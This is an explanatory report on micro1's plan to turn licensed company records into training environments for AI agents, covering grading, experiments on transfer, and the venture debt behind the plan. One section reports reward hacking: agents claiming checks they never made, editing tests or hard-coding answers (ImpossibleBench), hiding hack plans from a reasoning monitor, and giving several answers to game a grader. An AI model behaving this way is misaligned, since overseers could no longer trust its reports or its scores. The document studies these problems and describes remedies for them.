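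The drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that a small difference in scores can push the model as hard as a large one. If three attempts score 0.8 and one scores 1.0, the advantages are about −0.58 for each of the three and +1.73 for the best. They would be the same if three attempts had scored 0 and one had scored 1. If the scores differ only because the grader misread a note, the model learns from the misreading.

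### What the archive can't supply

In June, the clerk asked the warehouse manager about the extra $600. An agent might write to the supplier instead. Nobody at the company did that, so the archive contains no reply. The mock accounting system can handle a new action, because the effect of a payment on a balance can be calculated, but any reply from the supplier would be a guess.

Usually the builder writes a brief for the language model that plays the supplier. The builder might write that the sales clerk believes 16 pallets left the depot, but will offer a $300 credit if somebody sends her the delivery note. The agent will learn to dispute every bill if the simulated supplier gives in to every complaint, or to pay without objecting if the supplier never gives in. On the Norwest panel, Rohit Patel, a director at Meta's AI lab, warned about models "learning the wrong thing" because an environment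 leaves too much unspecified.

Other episodes in the archive can improve the guess. Suppose 17 of 20 earlier disputes with this supplier ended in a credit. A simulated supplier that gives in 85% of the time would probably be too generous, because clerks tend to complain when they have good evidence. An agent in training will make many weak complaints, and the 17 credits are a poor guide to how the supplier would treat those.

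A similar bias affects which episodes a builder finds. If a clerk spots a wrong invoice, the archive holds a chat about it, but an error nobody spots leaves only a payment that looks like all the others. The builder also has to include ordinary invoices that should be paid, because if every invoice in an environment is wrong, an agent can do well by objecting to all of them.

The employees' decision may also have been a mistake. If the grader rewarded agents for doing what the company did, attempt 3 would get full marks and the agent would learn to overpay. In this case a stock count revealed the error, but many offices would not have done one.

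Hindsight can also mislead a grader. If the delivery note had said 16 because the driver miscounted, paying $4,800 on 13 June would have been reasonable, since nobody could have known about the error then. A grader based on the July stock count would still penalize a careful agent for making that payment. An expert has to judge the decision by what the agent could have found out before the cut-off.

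Some of the reasoning was never written down. The files have no record of the phone call on 9 June, and the finance director didn't say why she was willing to pay. Perhaps the supplier had done the company a favour in May, or perhaps she was busy. If an expert makes up a reason, the agent may learn a rule that nobody at the company followed. micro1 asks sellers' staff to help explain their workflows, which should recover some of the missing reasons, but there may be nobody left to ask if the seller has closed down.

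### Scoring well without doing the job

An agent can sometimes earn a high score without doing what the builder wanted, which AI researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If the grader is weak, training will reinforce some behaviour that is useless or harmful.

The fifth criterion in the invoice rubric is easy to game. A language model reads the agent's note and judges whether it explains the difference. The agent could write "Checked against the delivery note: 15 pallets received" without opening the delivery note, perhaps because most mismatches in its training involved one missing pallet. If the guess is right, the grader awards the point, and the agent learns to claim checks it hasn't made.

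Mehta and colleagues had a language model judge the final response of each attempt, which works well if the task is to find a price or a compatible part. For the invoice, the grader would also need the log of the agent's actions to check whether the agent had opened the file.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measured how often agents exploit a weak grader. It changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks drawn from real software projects. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. The study measured models that had already finished training, so it doesn't show how they learned to cheat. Newer models cheat less, according to Barber and Denain,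 but their interviewees still named cheating as their top concern about quality.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also tried several remedies. Hiding the tests nearly ended the cheating, but it made agents worse at honest tasks because they could no longer check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them hurt honest performance less, though agents could still write code to fit a particular test. Stricter instructions worked very well on short programming problems and much less well on the larger projects. Giving agents a way to stop and report that the task was faulty cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 54% to 9%.

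That last remedy also suits office work. An agent that finds two conflicting delivery notes should be able to tell the finance director that it can't resolve the conflict. But the builder has to set the reward for this carefully. If asking for help always earns most of the points, the agent will ask about every invoice and save the director little work.

In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025), a second model caught far more hacks when it read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model during training for reasoning about a hack, it learned to hide its plans and kept hacking. Reading the reasoning is therefore a good way to find a weak grader, but using it to train the model is risky.

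The remedy is mostly repeated repair. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against hacking. In Microsoft's *Echoverse* (2026), developers run a model, find where it fails, correct the simulated world, tasks or graders there, and train again. They argue that improving existing worlds does more good than adding new ones. If they are right, micro1 could buy many archives and still be short of good environments, because the expert work comes after the purchase.

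### Other uses of the same records

A lab could also use the invoice dispute without building an environment, by training a model to predict the text of the emails and chats, much as developers do with web pages. The model would learn how people in purchasing write to each other. It would also learn that a clerk takes the manager's word and pays $4,800, because this training rewards matching the text whether or not the decision was good.

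Another method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce worked examples step by step. Barber and Denain report that it suits tasks for which a good example is easier to get than a reliable grader. The original records rarely contain such an example. They include the clerk's messages but probably not her clicks and searches, and she got the amount wrong. A lab can use an environment to produce examples by saving the agent's successful attempts. The software developer Will Brown similarly said in a talk reported by AI Engineer that anyone who can assess an answer doesn't have to write every solution beforehand.

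A lab can also use the same environment as a test by scoring the agent without changing the model. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseClawBench*, made 852 test tasks from records of AI agents working in real offices. They recovered the files each agent had used, rewrote the instructions, and added fixed rules and rubrics. They published their method but kept the tasks private because the records contained internal company information.

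micro1 tells sellers that their data may help both to train and to evaluate models. A lab has to keep those two uses apart, since an agent that has practised on the June invoice may simply remember that the answer is $4,500. Even a different invoice from the same supplier could be too similar. Training seems to be the larger market by far. An employee at one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumbered requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one.

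Finally, a lab or its supplier can turn one real dispute into dozens of artificial tasks. A language model could change the boxes to printer paper, the missing pallet to a wrong price and the helpful manager to one who is on holiday. The documents have to stay consistent, as they do when records are rewritten to protect privacy. If the model changes the price per pallet but not the invoice total, the rubric will reward the wrong answer.

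### How much of this micro1 does

micro1 sells its environments to AI labs under the name Realm. In a roadmap on its website, micro1 says that experts create and review the data, including data with rubrics, and that an AI system called Rhea looks for structural errors as the first of several quality checks.

In an example Ansari gave the Norwest panel, a tax expert defines the tasks that a model should master, such as collecting a customer's income statement, discussing ways to lower the tax bill and filing the return. This resembles the usual way of building an environment from an expert's knowledge, without a company archive. He also told the panel that company data was "not always a necessary component", and that human experts' work was the most important and most expensive ingredient. By October 2026, micro1 planned to spend $1 billion on company data.

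micro1 has also built at least one fictional business. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, which reposts a Forbes article, describes Roots, a mock holding company where agents practise financial services and manage complicated calendars. micro1 could use licensed records to make such an invented company more realistic, or it could rebuild the seller's own company up to a cut-off date, as in the frozen simulation that Inc. Russia describes. Rebuilding the seller's company would keep more of the detail that makes real records worth buying, but it would protect the seller less.

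micro1 has said much less about the hardest steps. Its roadmap and its page for sellers don't explain how it restores old databases, what it does when an agent takes an action that no employee took, or how it tests its graders against reward hacking. It most likely does some version of what Surge and Mercor do, since all three sell to the same kind of customer, and a lab would soon notice a grader that its model could fool.

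The roadmap does include a plan to rent out a different kind of grader, called a reward model, from May 2026. A reward model is an AI model that learns from experts' work how to score new attempts. micro1's example is a model for American income tax that would learn from expert returns covering every unusual case. Such a model could judge work for which nobody can write a clear list of criteria. But it would learn its standards from a limited number of examples, and an agent that practises against it for long enough may find answers that the model rates too highly.

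## Whether records from real companies make agents better

micro1 could fill its environments with invented companies, as Surge and Turing have done, and save itself the price of the records. It wants real ones because business involves "incomplete information, competing priorities and exceptions that require judgment", in the words of its announcement, which Constantin quoted. Agents that practise on such things should then do better at real work. For the plan to make sense, practice in a simulated workplace has to improve an agent, the improvement has to carry over to other workplaces, and real records have to work better than invented ones. Published experiments show that practice helps, and most suggest that the gain carries over. Hardly anyone has tested whether the records need to be real.

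### What agents gain from practice

Some of the most detailed experiments on office work come from Surge and Mercor, two of micro1's competitors. Both sell training material, so they benefit from good results and have little reason to publish bad ones.

Surge used its fictional computer-parts shop to train GLM 4.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify. Mehta and colleagues randomly split the shop's tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing, and the model went through the training tasks once. Its pass rate on the test rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, almost exactly the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model also became more careful. When a task asked for orders placed within 30 days after a customer's complaint, the untrained model compared the dates inconsistently, while the trained one checked each date and left out orders placed before the complaint.

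Mercor measures progress with its own test of professional work. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes the test's 480 tasks, which were written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each would take an experienced professional one or two hours. In Foody, Vidgen and Robinson's *Expert data drives model performance* (2026), GLM 4.6 was trained on 874 similar tasks set in other simulated companies. Its pass rate nearly doubled from 3.8%, but it still failed more than nine tasks in ten.

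One of those tasks resembles the invoice dispute in which nobody opened the delivery note. A lawyer has to check whether a company's payments to its shareholders comply with tax law. The untrained model found the payment records but declared the company compliant without checking that the payments matched each shareholder's stake. The trained model did the calculation and found that one shareholder had received too much.

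Mercor repeated the exercise on a larger scale in September. In its *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), training on 1,928 tasks raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger Chinese model, from 16.1% to 27.3%. Outsiders can check the result because Mercor released the trained model and its training program, and the 480 test tasks are public.

Before training, Mercor's engineers had also repaired the software the agent used. One PowerPoint tool, for instance, had returned an empty reply even when it worked. These repairs alone raised a smaller model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%, about as much as one round of training would have added on the faulty software. Anyone comparing two sets of company records would therefore have to use the same tools for both, because faulty tools could affect the result.

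### Whether the gain carries over

A higher score on new tasks in the same simulated company is weak evidence that an agent has become better at the work in general, because the test tasks share the training tasks' tools, graders and style. For example, an agent could learn that one shop's search tool returns at most 10 results, which might raise its scores on tasks in that shop without helping it anywhere else.

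Surge's researchers make this argument themselves in a later paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web browsers. The model could rarely do the tasks at first, so they had it imitate 3,000 good attempts by a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. Of 40 tasks held back from the same collection, it passed 4 (10%) before training and 11 (27.5%) after. The researchers treated that only as a sign that the training had worked, and they also tested the agent on five outside benchmarks and found that it improved on all of them.

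Mercor ran a similar check on a model trained on almost 2,000 of its tasks in law, consulting and finance. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) reports how the model did on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work from 44 occupations. The GDPval score is the share of a model's results that experts judge at least as good as the work they are compared with. The table shows selected results from both companies.

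| Outside test | What the agent does | Where it trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Helps a shop's customers | Surge's parts shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | Surge's parts shop | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Toolathlon | The same | Surge's 363 office tasks | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs software | Surge's 363 office tasks | 20.5% | 26.3% |
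| GDPval | Professional work | Mercor's professional tasks | 55.0% | 62.7% |

The software result is the most surprising, because none of the 363 training tasks involved programming. Mehta and colleagues compared attempts at 731 software tasks and found that the agent formally tested its work in 73% of them, up from 38% before training. Robinson found a similar improvement in medicine, which Mercor's training tasks also didn't cover. When asked for a diagnostic plan, the original model chose the right kinds of test but left out important details that the trained model included, such as taking biopsies during a colonoscopy.

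None of this evidence is conclusive. Surge trained the second agent only once, so part of the improvement could be luck, and some of the agent's training tools came from Toolathlon. The GDPval score also comes from a single run.

The agents seem to have learned habits more than facts about any trade. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercor's trained model wrote and ran code in 98% of its attempts, compared with 19% for the original model. Writing and running code is useful in almost any office, and an agent can learn to do it without a law firm's emails. Skills that transfer easily may depend less on which company's records an agent is trained on.

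*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study from Meta, gives a more direct reason to doubt that realism matters most. Liu, Guan and colleagues trained a small model in one of four simple text-based worlds and then tested it in the other three. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than training in a more realistic household did. The amount of information the agent had to sort through and the difficulty of planning ahead mattered more than realism. In early experiments, training also made the model worse in worlds it hadn't trained in, even as it improved in the one it had.

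The researchers then added small amounts of irrelevant information to what the agent saw, and it performed better elsewhere. This is encouraging for micro1, because company archives contain plenty of irrelevant information. But Liu and colleagues could add theirs at almost no cost. Their model and worlds were also very different from a strong modern agent in an office, so the experiment is a reason to test realism rather than dismiss it.

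### Real records against invented ones

All the workplaces in Surge's and Mercor's experiments were invented, so the results don't show whether records from real companies make agents better. They do support hiring experts to invent realistic workplaces. Professionals spend five to ten days creating each company in Mercor's test, according to *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. Mehta and colleagues think that realism helped their agent do well outside the shop, but they left the comparison with simpler, synthetic versions of the shop to future work.

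No published experiment appears to compare training on a real company's records with training on an invented company's while keeping everything else the same. The nearest, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues' *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), concerns searching for facts. Four small models learned to answer questions that required several searches, such as finding the hobby of a friend of somebody's sister. Each model trained once on 55,000 questions based on Wikipedia and once on the same number about fictional people, whose biographies a program assembled from templates.

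Training on real articles worked better when the test also used Wikipedia from 2018. The smallest Qwen model scored 56.7 out of 100 after training on real articles and 52.2 after training on fictional data. On newer tests, the advantage disappeared for the two Qwen models and shrank for the other two. Kabra and colleagues found that models trained on real articles were relying partly on facts they had already memorized, which isn't possible when the people in the training data are fictional.

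That shortcut should be a smaller problem with private records, since a model is unlikely to have memorised a lift company's invoices. But the advantage in familiar settings may well apply. An agent trained on the files of real accounting practices could do best in other accounting practices and improve little at warehouse work. This would suit micro1's aim of covering many industries, though the company would have to buy records in each of them.

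OpenPipe, a company that trained AI agents, used the public archive of real emails from Enron, the energy firm that collapsed in 2001, to teach a small model to answer questions about an inbox. Corbitt (2025), in *How to Train Your Agent*, reported that the model answered 96% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's much larger o3, and that training it cost about $80 in computing time. According to AI Engineer, the team wanted a large and varied inbox because answers would have been too easy to find in a few tidy, invented emails. The team doesn't seem to have trained a second agent on a large invented inbox, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Enron's emails were necessary.

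Programming offers better evidence because software projects publish their old bugs and fixes. Real bugs are slow to collect, so developers often have an AI model break working code on purpose. These artificial bugs can differ from the ones users report, so recent projects mix them with real ones, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025). *BugPilot* (2025) instead asked AI agents to add features to software and kept the bugs they introduced by accident. Training on these bugs improved a model by 2.1%, a gain that the same amount of other synthetic data didn't produce.

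That partly supports micro1's argument, since agents learned more from faults that resembled real ones. But those faults were still artificial, which is a reason for caution. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trained a model to turn real repairs back into faults. People found these faults more realistic than other synthetic ones, and they were nearly as hard as tasks designed by experts. A lab might therefore be able to generate more invoice disputes from real ones without losing much realism.

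Links between systems also matter. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of two versions of one model, each trained on 1,000 examples. The version that practised with one service at a time passed 12.8% of the test, and the version that practised with several services together passed 33.3%. This fits the preference among micro1 and other buyers for records that span several systems. But builders can also invent such links. CoworkEnv, a system in the same survey, generates requests and service records together and checks that they agree.

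### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would need perhaps 20 companies that let researchers see their raw records. Builders would use ten of them to make four sets of 1,000 tasks:

- from the raw records
- from the same records after cleaning
- from synthetic rewrites of them
- from invented companies in the same industries, by experts who had never seen the archives

The builders would spend equal time on each set and use the same tools and kinds of grader. The researchers would train several copies of the same model on each set, because results vary between training runs. They would then test all the agents on real tasks from the other ten companies, with judges who didn't know which agent had done the work.

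The gap between the agents trained on raw and cleaned records would show how much cleaning reduces performance. To measure how much the real records micro1 buys improve an agent, the researchers would compare the agents trained on cleaned records and on invented companies. Small gaps would be hard to detect. If one agent passes 30% of tasks and another 35%, the researchers would need nearly 1,400 separate test tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if both agents tried the same tasks.

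A second trial should give both teams the same budget. If an archive costs $500,000 and yields 500 good tasks, the records add $1,000 to the cost of each task, on top of the experts' pay for building it. The team using invented companies could spend that money on making more tasks or working longer on each. Real records might therefore produce better agents when the number of tasks is equal, but worse ones when spending is equal.

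A frontier lab with a few licensed archives could run most of this test privately, and some labs may have done so. If a lab ordered more records after training on its first batch, that would be better evidence for micro1 than Google's bid for Spirit's records.

### What cleaning may take away

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much training value company records lose when they are cleaned and rewritten, so one can only reason about the loss from the kind of work involved.

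For much office work the loss could be small. An agent can learn to compare an order with a delivery note without knowing the warehouse manager's real name. It needs the quantities, the prices and the sequence of events, which careful cleaning can preserve. The clutter that made Liu and colleagues' agent more adaptable can also remain after names are changed.

Removing private details does more harm to records of cases that require judgement. Deleting the hotel's price left the lift company's $900 discount unexplained, and deleting a mechanic's surgery could leave a postponed inspection unexplained. Illness, complaints and quarrels between staff cause many of the exceptions in an office, and they are also among the first things a privacy program should remove. micro1 has promised to remove private details, which would include some of the explanations for the exceptions it is paying for.

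Cleaning can remove information that the agent needs, in which case every attempt may fail and the model learns nothing. It can also change the right answer without anyone noticing, which is worse because the grader then rewards a mistake. A builder could estimate the damage by having experts solve 200 tasks with the cleaned files, then comparing their answers with those from the raw files. If the answers differed on 40 tasks, a fifth of the tasks would need repair or removal.

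The 8% limit in Google's deal with Spirit is a poor measure of this damage. Cleaning could delete 10% of an archive without harm if it removed only duplicate newsletters, or delete 1% and lose most of the explanations.

Synthetic rewriting can also make records too clear, because language models tend to write more clearly than a dispatcher does at the end of a shift. If a model turns "same as last time, ask Luis" into a complete explanation, the agent no longer has to find out what happened last time. A rewrite that protects the seller well may also change the records so much that they no longer describe the real company whose data micro1 bought.

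### How well agents do office work now

The best agents are already quite good at self-contained professional tasks. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% of the tasks on the new version of Mercor's test. Mercor had cut the test to 240 tasks and made the instructions and files clearer, so this figure can't be compared directly with the scores from the training experiments.

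Agents are less reliable than that figure suggests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model, passed 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. For the remaining tasks, an employer would have to find out which attempts had failed, and that could take much of the time the agent saved.

Mercor also found that some models had been giving several answers to raise the chance that one was right. Its old grader checked only for the correct answer and ignored any wrong ones. Under a stricter grader, some older models' scores fell by more than 20%, although most of the newest models' scores didn't fall. Ignoring wrong answers can make a test overstate office skills, since a banker who sends a client two different valuations hasn't finished the job.

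Some models are still weak at searching through messages. In the new test, experts put many of the missing details in emails and documents, where an employee would look for them. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of their attempts, even though their instructions mentioned the messages. They did much better when they searched. micro1's archives could provide plenty of practice at this, although Mercor's experts planted the details in this test themselves.

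The Remote Labor Index, a wider measure, gives agents freelance projects that people were paid to do. A project counts as a success if judges consider the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

That doesn't mean an agent can do 41% of remote jobs. A freelance project comes with a brief and the necessary files, and many projects in the index involve design, video or architecture. An employee in the lift company's office has to find out that the hotel is unhappy, remember what it was promised in March and persuade a colleague to help. The index doesn't test that sort of work, for which company records ought to be most useful. It also doesn't measure how much harm the failed projects would have done.

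Neither test shows what made the models better. Labs say little about the environments they use, so purchased company records may or may not have contributed to Fable's scores.

### Whether labs will need to buy records

Some labs have AI build the practice workplaces. DeepSeek considers it impractical to build as many as it needs by hand. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how the company's agents build environments on the same computers where other agents will train, and how an internal system then checks those environments. The *Agent World Model* (2026) project generated 1,000 environments, each with its own database, on the grounds that real systems are too expensive for agents that need thousands of attempts. This objection applies more strongly to practising on live business software than to using a copy of an old archive, which a lab can run as often as it likes.

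Generated tasks can be hard enough to be useful. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the best closed models solved at most 62% of one set. Training a model only on such tasks substantially improved its results on outside tests, while training it only on programming and search brought no improvement on the same tests. A model trained on the generated businesses of *AgentMercury* (2026) improved in seven of eight areas of company work, but its score in customer service management fell from 9.2 to 5.6.

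Generated environments are also limited to what somebody thinks to put in them. A language model can easily invent a late delivery. It is less likely to invent a supplier who always overbills in December because a temp does the invoices, though a clerk may know of one. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a "notable sim-to-real gap" with simulated environments. The Tongyi team used simulations for cheap practice and early experiments but moved to real conditions for the final training. Its agent did web research, and a good archive of company records might provide the real conditions for training office agents.

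Better general models could also reduce demand. Business Today notes that new models may need less training data and that the large labs could take over the work themselves. A model that already checks its calculations and reads the relevant messages has less to learn from another thousand invoices. Foody argued the opposite when Mercor raised $750 million in November, saying that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, according to PYMNTS. He sells that knowledge, but his argument is reasonable. As agents get better at ordinary invoices, which anybody can invent, the cases they still fail at are unusual ones that only an insider can describe.

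Both could be right about different records. Labs will probably have little use for more archives of routine paperwork if agents can quickly generate something similar. They may still pay well for records of unusual work, long disputes with a known outcome, and fresh records to check their simulations against. Even then, a lab that can generate convincing variations might want three good archives from accounting practices instead of three hundred.

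## Where the $1 billion comes from and how it could be earned back

If micro1 buys three hundred accounting archives and labs want only three, it will still have to repay whatever it borrowed to buy the rest. The plan therefore depends on the cost of the loans and on how many customers will pay for the same data.

### The two lenders

Citi lends to companies and arranges large loans that it shares with other lenders, so it may be lending micro1 its own money or finding part of the money elsewhere. The bank already finances AI companies. Asianet Newsable's *SMCI-Backed Argentum AI In Talks To Secure $5B To Finance Chip Buying* mentions a $3.5 billion Citi facility that Nebius, which rents out computing power, is using to buy chips and expand its data centres.

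Hercules is a business development company, a type of US investment fund that lends to smaller businesses and passes most of its income to shareholders. According to edgar.tools' *Hercules Capital, Inc*, it mainly makes secured loans to technology and life-science companies that already have venture investors. Hercules Capital's *Latest Financial Results* lists $4.64 billion in loans at the end of September 2026 and $506.6 million in liquidity, the money it could readily draw on. Lending micro1 $500 million would have used nearly all of that liquidity. Two loans featured in Hercules Capital's *2025 in Review* were much smaller: $125 million to the software company ClickUp and $150 million to Saronic, which builds unmanned boats. Hercules also manages private funds that could take a share of a bigger loan.

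The interest rate and length of micro1's loans are not public, but Hercules may disclose some of these terms, because it has to list its borrowers every quarter with the size, interest rate and due date of each loan. Hercules Capital's *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers the period to 30 June, more than three months before micro1 announced its plan, and the next quarter ended nine days before the announcement. A loan signed in October would therefore normally first appear in the annual report for 2026, due early in 2027, unless only the private funds hold it.

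Lenders often promise more than they pay out at first. Hercules Capital (2026) reported $2.74 billion of new commitments and $1.35 billion of funding in the first half of the year. Part of the gap is due to timing, but venture lenders also commonly hold money back until the borrower reaches agreed targets. micro1 may have to show that its first archives sell before it can borrow for the next ones.

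### Why borrow instead of selling shares

Venture debt is lending to young, fast-growing companies, usually secured by their assets. Micro1 could have sold more shares instead. At its last valuation of $4.1 billion, selling $1 billion of new shares would have given the buyers just under 20% of the company and cut Ansari's stake from about 38% to 31%. If micro1 then tripled in value, those shares would be worth about $3 billion, while lenders would get back only their $1 billion and the interest.

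The interest is expensive, though. Hercules's loans earned it 12.0% a year in the second quarter of 2026, or 13.4% including extra income such as fees for early repayment. Trinity Capital (2026), another venture lender, reported 15.2% for the third quarter, also including such fees. Citi would probably charge less, because it can fund loans with cheap deposits. The calculations in this section use 12% for the whole sum, which may be a little high. Once micro1 borrowed the full $1 billion, it would owe $120 million a year in interest, or $10 million a month.

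A lender earning 12% needs more than eight years of interest from one loan to make up for losing another of the same size, so venture lenders want protection. They often ask for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a lender has the right to buy $5 million of shares at today's price and the price triples, it gains $10 million. Lenders also ask for security, meaning assets they can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. Hercules's newest private funds favour first-lien loans, according to *Hercules Adviser Surpassed $2.3 Billion in Investable Capital*. A first lien gives a lender the right to be repaid from the sale of those assets before other creditors.

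The usual security is a claim on nearly everything the company has, including its bank accounts, software and unpaid invoices. Lenders may also require it to keep a minimum amount of cash. Invoices are especially useful as security because a large customer will probably pay them even if the borrower goes bankrupt. If micro1's customers take two months to pay, they would owe $172 million at September's sales of $86 million, and a lender willing to advance 80% of that would lend about $138 million. The rest of the $1 billion would need other backing.

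### Whether company data can serve as security

The obvious security for the loans is the data they will buy. But an email archive is much harder to resell than a chip, which makes good security because a lender can repossess it and sell it to any data centre.

If the lift company from the earlier example licenses its records to micro1, the lift company still owns them, and the contract may forbid micro1 from transferring the licence. American commercial law generally lets a lender take the licence as security despite such a ban. But the lender usually can't use the records, or make the lift company deal with a new licensee, unless the lift company agrees.

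micro1 has also promised to delete records on request, subject to the agreed terms, so some of the security could disappear at the worst moment. Something similar happened at 23andMe, the genetic-testing company that went bankrupt in March 2025. About 1.9 million customers asked it to delete their data before the sale. A non-profit organisation led by 23andMe's co-founder still paid $305 million for the business, so personal data can be worth a lot in a bankruptcy. Hercules has some experience of this case, since Hercules Capital's *Quarterly report [Sections 13 or 15(d)]* (2026) shows that it owned 23andMe shares when the company collapsed.

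Archives that micro1 buys outright are better collateral than those it licenses. So are the environments it builds, since it presumably owns their tools, tasks and rubrics. But if an environment contains rewritten versions of licensed emails, the limits in the licence may apply to those too.

The data also loses value as models improve. An invoice dispute that an agent fails to resolve today may be too easy to teach next year's model anything. Nobody has published a rate for this decline. For illustration, if micro1 spent $83 million a month for a year and each archive lost half its resale value every six months, the archives would be worth about $570 million at the end of the year, against $1 billion of debt. If the value took a year to halve, they would be worth about $740 million. Both figures assume that micro1 could have resold each archive at cost on the day it bought it.

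Signed orders from labs would be much stronger security than the archives. Argentum AI, which rents out AI chips, already had over $12 billion in contracted revenue when it was negotiating to borrow $5 billion for more chips, Asianet Newsable reports. Constantin mentions no such orders for micro1. The lenders are probably relying more on micro1's sales and the value of the whole company than on the archives.

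A business that sells to micro1 should find out what happens to its data if micro1 can't repay its lenders. Lenders will want licences that they or a new owner could take over. The lift company might license its emails to micro1 and later find that whoever bought micro1's assets has them. It can ask for a clause that requires its consent to a transfer or ends the licence if one happens, although a right to end the licence may not be enforceable once micro1 is in bankruptcy.

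### What micro1 earns

micro1's September figures come from Ansari. He told Forbes that the company took in about $86 million that month and made a net profit of $11 million, Chouhan reports. Business Today adds that revenue over the past 12 months was about $450 million and that by Ansari's account micro1 has been profitable for about a year.

A run rate scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. For September it is 12 × $86 million, or about $1.03 billion, more than twice what micro1 took in over 12 months. Both figures can be right because the company has grown so fast. Ansari told the Los Angeles Times that the run rate was $200 million in February. Inc. Russia, summarising a TechCrunch report based on an unnamed source, put it at $500 million in August.

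The latest increase is surprisingly steep. A run rate of $500 million is about $42 million a month, so monthly revenue seems to have doubled between the August report and September. That could reflect lasting growth or a few large datasets sold in one month. The Information reports that Fleet, a start-up that builds training environments, calculates its run rate by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four. This method is less sensitive to a single good month. If micro1 made $42 million in each of July and August, its run rate by this method would be about $680 million.

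The $450 million most likely covers a year that ended in October or November, which would mean that September wasn't a fluke. A rough estimate, made by drawing straight lines between the reported run rates, gives only about $320 million for the year to September. If October and November were as good as September, the total for the year to November would be about $480 million.

Most of this money doesn't stay with micro1. If a lab pays $100 for an hour of a doctor's time and the doctor gets $65, micro1's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $35. Inc. Russia writes that micro1 keeps 60–70% of its gross revenue and that its net revenue is therefore $150–200 million a year. These figures conflict because 60–70% of $500 million is $300–350 million. The net figure is right only if micro1 pays out 60–70% and keeps 30–40%.

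That is probably what TechCrunch's source meant, since Mercor's business works much the same way. *Mercor*, a newsletter article by selinasstack, puts Mercor's share at about 35%. If micro1 also keeps 30–40%, it had about $26–34 million left in September after paying its experts. Under the plan, it would spend $83 million a month on records, about three times as much.

micro1's recruiting page lists more than $200 million "generated for partners", which the same arithmetic makes doubtful. If micro1 kept 30–40% of $450 million, it had $135–180 million left after paying experts. It couldn't have paid $200 million for company records out of that and still made a profit, unless investors or lenders supplied part of the money or the accounts spread the cost over later years.

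Spreading the cost of the records over their useful life is a normal accounting method, and it could make the plan look better in micro1's reported profit than in its bank balance. If micro1 charges each purchase against profit immediately, buying $83 million of records in a month would turn September's $11 million profit into a $72 million loss, before any sales of the new material. If it expects the records to be useful for two years, it can charge 1/24 of the price each month, so the first month's purchases would reduce profit by only about $3.5 million a month. Micro1 spends the cash at the same speed either way, and the bank balance matters more to a lender.

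Interest also has to come out of the cash. At $10 million a month, it would take almost all of a profit like September's, so micro1 can't repay $1 billion from its present business in any reasonable time and has to earn the money from the new data.

### Selling the same archive several times

The appeal of data is that micro1 can buy and process an archive once and then sell the result to several labs. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct costs of what was sold. If C is the price of the records, P the cost of turning them into tasks, n the number of customers and p the price each one pays:

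gross margin = 1 − (C + P)/(np)

Suppose micro1 pays the lift company $500,000. Experts then make 250 tasks, spending 20 hours on each at $100 an hour, which costs another $500,000. The hourly rate is within the usual $60 to $170 that Ekonomim's *Türk genç 24 yaşında veri imparatorluğu kurdu* gives for micro1's experts. Each lab pays $1.2 million, an invented price because labs don't publish what they pay for such packages.

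The third column of figures assumes that micro1 borrowed the price of the records for one year at 12%, which costs $60,000 in interest. The last column again leaves out interest but assumes that each new customer pays 30% less than the one before.

| Customers | Sales at full price | Gross margin | Margin after interest | Gross margin if prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2 million | 17% | 12% | 17% |
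| 3 | $3.6 million | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| 5 | $6 million | 83% | 82% | 70% |

If micro1 has only one customer, interest takes nearly a third of a small profit. Interest hardly matters with five customers, and profit then depends on whether the fourth and fifth labs pay full price for data that three competitors already have.

Off-the-shelf datasets, which a supplier makes once and sells to many customers, earn micro1 gross margins of 80–90%, according to Inc. Russia. In the example, micro1 would need five full-price customers to reach 80% and nine to reach 90%. But the 80–90% figure predates the $1 billion plan, and the article discusses it alongside synthetic data, such as video descriptions that software writes without human help. Such data is cheap to make, so it may need only two or three customers to reach those margins, whereas a company archive costs a lot before anyone has turned it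 into tasks.

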